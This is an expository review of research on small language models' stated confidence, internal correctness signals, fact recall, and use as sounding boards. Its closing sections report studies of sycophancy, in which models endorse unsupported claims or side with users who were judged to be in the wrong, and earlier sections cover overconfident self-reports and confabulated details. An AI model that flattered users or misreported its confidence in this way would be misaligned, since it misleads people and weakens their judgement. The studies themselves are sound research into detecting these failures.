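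On average, 91.7% of the confidence ratings were 95% or higher. The lowest share for any model was 72.4%. In more than 500 answers, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a rating below 50%.

AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the ratings carried some information, which came from the minority of answers with lower ratings. An unusually low rating from one of these models, such as 60%, is a reason to check the answer, but a rating of 95% is little reason to trust it, because most wrong answers get that rating too. Cacioli classed all seven sets of ratings as invalid for judging individual answers.

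Stated confidence was a little more informative when averaged over the seven models, though someone running a single model on a laptop doesn't have that average. Questions that fewer models got right tended to receive lower average confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.50.

Cacioli then replaced the percentage with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the models had answered about 59% to 76% of questions correctly, and under the new prompt all five fell below 5%. Most replies from the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, were unreadable. Llama 3.1 8B gave a readable reply to 31% of questions and got 65% of those right. The DeepSeek version gave a readable reply to 14% and got a quarter of those right.

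The prompt may have caused this result. It asked for a rating of "the answer above", with no reasoning or explanation, before the model had answered, so some models may have skipped the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that prompt than against verbal scales in general.

Cacioli used one minimal prompt for each format and always took the most probable token. A more detailed prompt or some randomness in sampling might produce more varied ratings. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It tested five model configurations with nine ways of scoring a model's evaluation of its own answers, and found that small models ranked their answers about as well as much larger ones. Token probabilities and hidden states may also hold more information than the written number.

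### Are larger models any better?

In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 2 on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Model | Right, first task | Average stated confidence | Right, second task | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
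| Llama 2 7B | 85.5% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.3% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.1% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 93.8% |

The two smaller models put practically every answer in the top tenth of the confidence scale. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, varied its ratings more. On the first task, 53% of them were in the top tenth and most of the rest were between 70% and 90%. Stated confidence therefore changed with model size, unlike in Shen's models. But Rai and colleagues don't report whether the largest model gave its lower ratings to its wrong answers, so a lower rating may not mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong. They had also trained all three models for these two tasks, which makes them unlike ordinary chat models.

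Many commercial models have the same problem. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues tested 15 of them on 200 private questions about spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They mainly used the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

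Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. The comparison is a little harsh, because it is harder to predict whether an answer is correct when a model is right about half the time than when it is nearly always wrong. A fairer baseline is the score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time, which is $a(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$. The last column below shows this baseline, calculated from the published accuracies.

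| Model | Right | Brier score | Score for stating its accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

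Claude Opus 4.1 meets this standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's varied ratings were no better than writing "69%" after every answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than a constant. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered in that series, beat several larger models from other companies. Within each developer's range, the larger model of a generation usually did better, so size seems to help, but larger models don't always do better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

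How a model is asked for its confidence can matter as much as which model it is. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models keep or withdraw each answer and decide whether to bet on it, instead of stating a percentage. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers and had an AUROC of 0.522, although it had one of the two best Brier scores in the other study. The two studies also used different questions, so the format may not explain all of the difference in results.

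DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.031, which is close to a perfect ranking in reverse. It was right on 98.6% of the answers it withdrew and 25.3% of those it kept. It may have misinterpreted the options, though Cacioli doesn't test this. In the Gemma 3 family, AUROC rose from 0.483 at 1 billion parameters to 0.615 at 12 billion and 0.631 at 27 billion, so most of the gain came below the size limit for a small model.

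### Training a model to state useful confidence

A model can be right on some questions every time and wrong on others every time, so its repeated answers can be used to train it to state its confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of right answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to write that percentage after its answer.

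Under the registered plan, training used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it mistakes. But AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Nearly all of the remaining examples had a target confidence of 95%, so the model could learn to write 95% whatever the question.

After seeing the failure, Cacioli switched to training on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22.3% of the questions it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%. Someone who knows this can use the ratings by treating 95% as "probably right". Cacioli also trained another copy with the same targets assigned to random questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

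Accuracy still fell by 7.5 percentage points, almost the same drop as with the filtered examples, so learning from wrong answers probably wasn't the main reason. On MMLU, a set of exam questions not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. These results come from one model trained once, and nobody has yet repeated the successful version as a registered test.

Other methods change what the training rewards. ConfTuner (2025) fine-tunes a model with a rule similar to the Brier score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes two more. ADVICE is based on the idea that models are overconfident partly because their confidence ratings don't depend on the answer they have just given. ORCE trains the answer and the confidence separately.

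Reinforcement learning can also include a calibration reward. A method called RLCR gives each reply

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 95% costs about 0.90 points, and the same answer at 5% costs almost nothing. For an answer with a given chance of being right, the model earns most on average by stating exactly that chance.

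*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains why this reward works less well than it should. Training can reinforce only the confidence values that a model produces. Qwen3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and the roughly 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 E2B gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of the replies were wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a value is at most proportional to how often the model produces it, so a model that almost never writes 20% learns very slowly to write it when it would be right.

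Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one gets 20%. The researchers balance the examples so that every target appears equally often, and the model learns reasoning only from the right answers. They trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics and general questions, many of the latter factual.

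| Qwen3 8B | Maths: right | ECE | AUROC | General: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Even before this training, Qwen3 8B's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than that of any model in Shen's study. Writing out its reasoning first may have helped, but the questions were also different. The combined training made its confidence quite informative on mathematics without reducing accuracy. On general questions, AUROC rose by only about 0.06, and the model remained overconfident. CalibSFT alone improved ECE on these questions but lowered AUROC.

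The method also works on a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered its average ECE over six question sets from 0.234 to 0.125 and raised its average AUROC from 0.705 to 0.740. The Qwen3 8B averages cover different question sets, so these results don't show which size benefits more.

### Could better calibration make a model easier to sway?

De Marez and colleagues found that truth margins help a model keep a right answer when a user endorses a wrong one. Reducing a model's overconfidence might also shrink these margins, and weaker pressure from the user would then be enough to change its answer.

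Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't apply to every method. Platt scaling changes the number after the model has written it, without changing the model. Training a model to write different numbers might also leave its margins intact, since the written number and the token probabilities are only loosely connected. In Cacioli's trivia test, the probability of an answer's tokens barely predicted the confidence the model stated. High stated confidence doesn't reliably prevent a model from switching its answer, either. De Marez and colleagues cite a case from Sharma and colleagues' work in which GPT-4 switched its answer at a confidence of 98.9%.

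The risk seems greater when confidence training also changes the answers, as it did in Gemma 3 4B. Researchers could test this directly by comparing how often that model flips before and after the training.

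## Does a small model carry an unspoken signal of whether it is recalling or inventing?

Most small models that researchers have examined carry some signal of whether an answer is likely to be right, even when their stated confidence hardly varies. On factual questions this signal is moderate at best, and no study has yet shown that it distinguishes recalled answers from invented ones.

A model may write "95%" after almost every answer because it has no internal signal of its reliability, or because it has one that the number doesn't reflect. If the signal exists, software could read it directly, or further training could make the model report it. Otherwise, a user can only check answers against another source.

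### Where to look for a signal

One method has the model judge its own answer. The software collects an answer, then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, with A for yes and B for no. It ignores the written reply and reads the probabilities of the two letters:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

If A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.20, P(True) is 0.75. The most probable reply is "A", as it would be if A had a probability of 0.99, so the probabilities contain information that is missing from the reply.

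Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and see how often the answers agree. Counting matches works for short answers, but longer ones can say the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, the method of *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

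$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean "Canberra", 0.67 if six mean "Canberra" and four mean "Sydney", and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings.

Checking whether a model's answers agree doesn't expose an invention that the model repeats every time. If it named Henri Vasseur as the workshop's owner in all ten answers, the entropy would be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. Small models may be prone to this, judging by the small range of names and titles in the references they invented.

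The third method is to train a classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states. Researchers record the hidden state $h$ at one layer for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight for each number in $h$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

They then test the probe on questions it hasn't seen. The language model itself doesn't change. A probe that does well shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with errors, such as the length of the question.

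### Does self-assessment need a large model?

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and reported that it worked better in larger models. A small model would then store fewer facts and also be worse at estimating whether its answers are true.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, dispute the second handicap. They tested five models on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and medicine (MedMCQA), and compared nine ways of scoring an answer. One is P(True) for a single answer, and two use the probability of the answer's own tokens. In the other six, the model produces four answers and either compares them or judges each one separately. In one example, GPT-4.1 gave four answers to a question about which US state produces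 the most peaches. The three that named California scored 0.98 or 0.99, and the one that named Georgia scored 0.42.

The table gives the AUROC for P(True), followed in brackets by the AUROC of whichever method worked best for that model and question set.

| Model | Misconceptions | Academic subjects | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.62) | 0.64 (0.67) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.51 (0.69) | 0.51 (0.65) | 0.50 (0.74) |
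| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.73 (0.73) | 0.66 (0.69) | 0.67 (0.69) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.71 (0.73) | 0.67 (0.70) | 0.67 (0.70) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.57 (0.62) | 0.67 (0.72) | 0.65 (0.74) |

Ministral 3 3B's single answers were right on 36%, 35% and 20% of the questions in the three sets, compared with 65%, 56% and 42% for GPT-4.1. Its best scores still separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-4.1's did on academic subjects and medicine, but not on misconceptions.

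The bracketed figures overstate every model's performance, because Kapikiran and colleagues chose the best of nine methods after seeing the results. Someone setting up a model would have to choose beforehand, and the best method differed from one question set to the next. Comparing the models on P(True) alone avoids this problem, and larger models still show no clear advantage. With that method, Ministral scored five points higher than GPT-4.1 on academic subjects, one point higher on medicine and 14 points lower on misconceptions.

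The comparison has other weaknesses. The five models come from four developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and gpt-oss-120b graded all the answers, including its own. An equal AUROC also doesn't prove an equal ability to judge answers, because many of a weak model's errors are on questions far beyond it, and those errors may be easier to detect than a strong model's near misses.

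None of these scores is high enough to rely on alone. Ministral's best result was 0.74 on medicine, where only 19% of its answers were right. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the top-scoring fifth of its answers would be right about 41% of the time, which is twice its overall rate but still less than half.

When Kapikiran and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list of the model's own answers and used its probability as a sign of doubt, AUROC rose in 11 of 12 comparisons for GPT-4.1 and Ministral. But they removed duplicate answers before scoring, which discards how often the model repeated each answer, so the study doesn't test agreement between samples.

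### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could also have an internal signal, present before it has an answer, of whether it recognizes the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and to "Turquoise Submarine".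 The same two directions distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names of each kind to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model refused some of them without any intervention. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost all of them, and it also refused to answer about a well-known player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model then invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

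The researchers found the directions in the base model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Instruction tuning therefore seems to use a signal that already existed. The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama. The interventions were strong, at about twice the usual size of the hidden state, so they show that the directions can have these effects but not how much they contribute in ordinary use.

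A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. The Eiffel Tower is one of the most familiar names in any model's training text, so a question about a fire in a workshop during its construction would probably activate the "known" direction. If refusals depend mainly on unfamiliar names, a model may be most likely to invent obscure details about famous things. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test that case, but they found other directions that seemed to represent uncertainty and helped predict wrong answers.

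*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) later linked refusals to more general measures of confidence in four models, one of them from DeepSeek. Stated confidence and a separate, better calibrated measure each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. However, unfamiliar names don't reliably trigger a refusal, as the requests about nonexistent software packages showed.

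### What probes detect that stated confidence misses

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. Each model was given an earlier step with either the right result or a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large, and had to continue from there. They tested Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B with and without extended reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

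In every model, a probe detected errors in the earlier step with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and it scored above 0.91 on a type of error absent from its training data. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always chose one end of the scale or the other, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends. Without extended reasoning, no model expressed doubt on any of its 258 problems.

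The same probe couldn't predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Even without a planted error, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so few answers could change from right to wrong and these estimates are probably imprecise. Still, the probe detected a wrong number in the text, not the model's chance of success. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the faulty step, the probe raised far fewer alarms, but accuracy hardly improved.

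A month later, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared probes with the simpler method of reading the model's output. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. They then compared the written answer, the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a probe tested on kinds of argument it hadn't been trained on.

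| Model | Written answers right | AUROC of yes/no probabilities | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered "yes" every time, so its written answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But "yes" was more probable for valid conclusions, and a probe added about 0.08 to the AUROC. In the larger models, the probe added only 0.01. The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model's, mainly because 113 of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

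The probe's advantage depends on the task. Villuri and colleagues also gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model a series of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated end point was right. For paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70 and the yes/no probabilities scored 0.59. For four to six moves, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, so there was little signal for a probe to detect, probably because the model couldn't follow the longer paths at all.

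When the models had to write a conclusion themselves, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Many wrong answers were obvious fragments. Research on hidden knowledge therefore needs to compare probes with predictions based on visible features. Even in the yes/no test, a probe given the conclusion without its premises scored 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves.

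Both studies test whether a model can detect faulty reasoning in its prompt. The prompt contains all the information the model needs, whereas a question about an obscure person depends on what the model has stored. A high score on such a test doesn't imply a high score on factual recall, where Kapikiran and colleagues measured much lower scores.

### Why the signal doesn't reach the written confidence

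*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence based on token probabilities for the same answers. Stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. The gap was largest when the model was usually wrong and the probability for its first token was spread over several possibilities, but it still wrote a high number. In those cases, the token probabilities showed doubt that the stated confidence did not.

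In the yes/no test, most of the lost accuracy came from a misplaced threshold. The 0.6-billion model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" on every question, so it always wrote "yes", but the difference tended to be larger when "yes" was correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off, counting an answer as "yes" only when "yes" was about 19 times as probable as "no", and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it balanced the two probabilities. The base version of the model also favoured "yes", so training on human ratings didn't create the problem.

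Moving a threshold can't repair stated percentages when most answers have received the same number, so they need a further explanation.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that models represent correctness and stated confidence separately. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and had each model answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. They then used a probe to predict this accuracy from the model's hidden state before it began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. Another probe explained 85% of the variation in the model's stated confidence when the prompt asked only for a rating.

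They then measured the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It was below 0.04 in every layer, about what one would expect from two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. So the model's stated confidence can rise or fall without following its accuracy.

With a different way of calculating the directions, their similarity depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and did the same for low and high accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the similarity between these directions reached +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were partly opposed.

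Miao and Ungar suggest that reasoning about a problem interferes with the model's judgment of its chance of success, because the model mistakes effort for competence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they measured the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have. Qwen3 8B's fairly informative ratings on mathematics also suggest that reasoning first doesn't always harm confidence ratings.

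If a model carries the signal but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it, adjusting that confidence should improve calibration without teaching the model any facts. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question, then shifted the hidden state along the confidence direction until the stated confidence was close to the target. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5, from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral. Each corrected confidence is the average of 50 ratings, which would be slow to generate on a laptop, and the probe needs questions with known answers.

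This result supports the idea of a reporting failure, but the probe may mostly measure how hard a question is. It reads the model before the answer exists, so it gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own conclusions, a few measures of difficulty taken from the question alone, such as the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe that read the model beforehand.

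Training can also change how a model turns its hidden states into a confidence rating. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) tracked Llama 3 8B's confidence across its layers. Before confidence training, the model's ratings for right answers and many wrong ones ended in the highest range. After training, the late layers moved many of the wrong answers into the lowest range rather than lowering every rating. The hidden states must therefore have contained some information about errors, though training may have strengthened it.

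### Facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the passage that leads up to it and had the model complete the sentence or answer a question. Then they removed the passage and asked about the fact in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played its first concert but not which band played its first concert at that club.

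The large commercial models had stored nearly all the facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of them when given the passage, but without it they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third unless they could reason first. In Gemma 3, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Most of the smallest model's errors therefore come from missing facts. In the larger models, a greater share of errors involved facts that they had stored but couldn't retrieve.

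The models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce. When Calderon and colleagues reversed the questions, nearly all the models did worse if the questions were open. With four options, the reversed questions were no harder, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. This suggests that judging an answer can reveal more than producing one. Judging can't help with a fact the model never stored, except that every option might seem equally unfamiliar.

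When models trained for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason step by step worked less well. At 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to answer correctly consistently. Someone who reads only one reply could therefore be worse off.

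Calderon and colleagues sorted facts by how the models answered. They didn't check whether anything inside a model distinguishes a missing fact from one it can't retrieve, or whether the model could report the difference.

### Can a model tell its own words from the user's?

Psychologists call the ability to tell whether a memory came from the outside world or from imagination reality monitoring. In people, failures of this ability are associated with confabulation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of it for six models, the smallest being Gemma 3 12B.

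In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and copied the second one, or received one word and made up a partner for it. The researchers then asked whether the second word had come from the user or from the model. When they asked straight away, every model correctly identified all of its own words, which were still in the conversation. But when the steps took place over several turns, Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 47.9% of the user's words, about what guessing would give, while Llama 3.3 70B identified all of them.

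Gemma 3 12B made no mistakes about its own words but attributed about half of the user's words to itself, so it wasn't guessing throughout. Copying errors don't explain this, because it named the right source for only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly. In the version that put all the steps in one turn, it often miscopied the word but always named the right source when the copy was correct.

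The bias reversed when the researchers asked about sources only after a whole series of pairs. Without feedback, the six models correctly identified 76% of the user's words on average but only 38% of their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. The models' confidence in this delayed test did not indicate whether they had identified the source correctly.

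In a longer conversation, a similar mistake could lead the model to treat the invented workshop fire as something the user had mentioned, and to build further claims on it. The experiment doesn't test that, and its made-up words are neither true nor false. It also concerns text from the same conversation, whereas the model has to draw on its training to answer a factual question.

### What a direct test would need

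Nearly all of the figures above measure whether an answer is right, which is a different question from whether the model recalled or invented it.

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled from training | Known fact | Learned misconception |
| Invented | Lucky guess | Confabulation |

Researchers judge P(True), agreement between samples and most probes by how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A popular myth repeated with confidence counts against these methods, even though the model has recalled the myth accurately. A lucky guess with a low score also counts against them, even though a low score is appropriate when the model has no memory of the fact. Testing whether a model carries a signal that it is confabulating requires separating recalled answers from invented ones, whether or not they are correct.

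Researchers would therefore have to establish where each statement came from before looking for a signal. The rephrasing test of Kim and colleagues and the passage completion of Calderon and colleagues could help identify missing facts. If the model's training data were public, researchers could also check whether a claim had appeared there. They would also have to match the questions for difficulty and how famous the names are. Otherwise a probe could do well just by detecting obscure questions.

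The most useful comparison would be between learned misconceptions and confabulations, because both are false. If the signal was equally low for both, it would track error, but if it was low only for confabulations, that would be evidence that the model represents the absence of a memory. To show that the model can use the signal, researchers would then have to strengthen or weaken it, as Ferrando and colleagues did for names, and check whether the model becomes more or less willing to admit that it doesn't know.

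## When is a small model useful as a sounding board?

A small model can help someone put a half-formed thought into words, but it is a poor judge of whether the thought is right. People who want a sounding board often want both kinds of help. Most of the benefit of putting a thought into words comes from the effort of explaining it, so the listener needs to know very little. A judgement is useful only if a bad idea would be judged differently, so it can't depend on what the speaker hopes to hear.

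### Listeners that know nothing

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations without any knowledge of their subject. It searched each sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your", and put the result into a stock reply. "I am unhappy about my job" might produce "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world. People still confided in the program. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

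Programmers sometimes use a listener that doesn't reply. In *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999), Andrew Hunt and David Thomas recommend explaining faulty code step by step to another person, or to a rubber duck. Explaining the code makes the programmer state assumptions they would otherwise skip, and the mistake is often in one of them.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Learning from Explaining*, Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert (2008) gave pattern problems to 54 children aged four and five. The children learned the correct answers, then either explained them to their mothers, explained them to themselves or repeated them. The mothers only listened. Both kinds of explaining improved the children's later accuracy, and those who had explained to their mothers did best on new kinds of problem.

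However, these children were explaining answers they knew to be correct. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) found that explaining could slow adults' learning when a pattern had exceptions, apparently because the adults held on to a rule that didn't always work. Explaining a mistaken idea may therefore make it seem more convincing.

Neither experiment used a chatbot, and unlike a silent listener, a small model adds its own claims and opinions. A user can make it more like ELIZA by telling it to give no verdict and to either ask one short question at a time or restate what the user wrote. If the restatement is wrong, the user can reread the original text to see whether it was unclear or the model misread it.

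### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a model's agreement should change a person's mind. Suppose someone thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and that the model agrees with 90% of good ideas and 85% of bad ones. If it agrees with this one, the chance that the idea is good becomes

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.50}{0.90 \times 0.50 + 0.85 \times 0.50} \approx 0.51$$

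The model's agreement has moved the person's belief by about one percentage point. Agreement from a friend who agrees with 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones would raise it from 50% to 73%. The friend's agreement is more informative because it depends more on whether the idea is good. Asking the model the same thing ten times won't make its agreement as informative, because whatever made it agree the first time will probably make it agree again.

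Some real figures are even less informative than this example. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes tests that gave a model opposing stances on the same topics. The model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt framed the exchange as a chat with a casual friend, 5% without that framing, and 2% when the prompt told it to be an expert giving an honest assessment. It endorsed both sides in the friendly version and almost nothing in the other two, so none of the three helps a user choose between the stances.

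Small models also agree when they shouldn't. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models, eight of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer. With neutral wording, Llama 3.2 3B agreed with 50% of statements that rested on unsupported assumptions, such as a claim to know what another person was thinking. Qwen3 14B sided with the poster in 42% of Reddit disputes where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The tests didn't include a matching set of sound statements or blameless posters, so they can't show how much more often these models agree when they should.

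### What agreement does to people

Even if a model's agreement is weak evidence, people don't treat it that way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round live chat with a model set up to support or criticise them. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes, ambiguous conflicts for this experiment to limit distress and leave room for people to change their minds.

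The table shows the average difference between people who received support and people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
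| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, where people knew the whole story, but participants still felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Participants also wrote to the other person involved, and 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

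People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. They rated the supportive replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. Feeling that a conversation helped is therefore poor evidence that it did.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each difference may come from the criticism rather than the support. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often read neutral replies as approval. They also measured people's intentions, not their later behavior.

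Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. In their account, a sycophantic chatbot selects examples that fit the user's idea. The examples may all be true, but the user treats them as a fair sample of the world.

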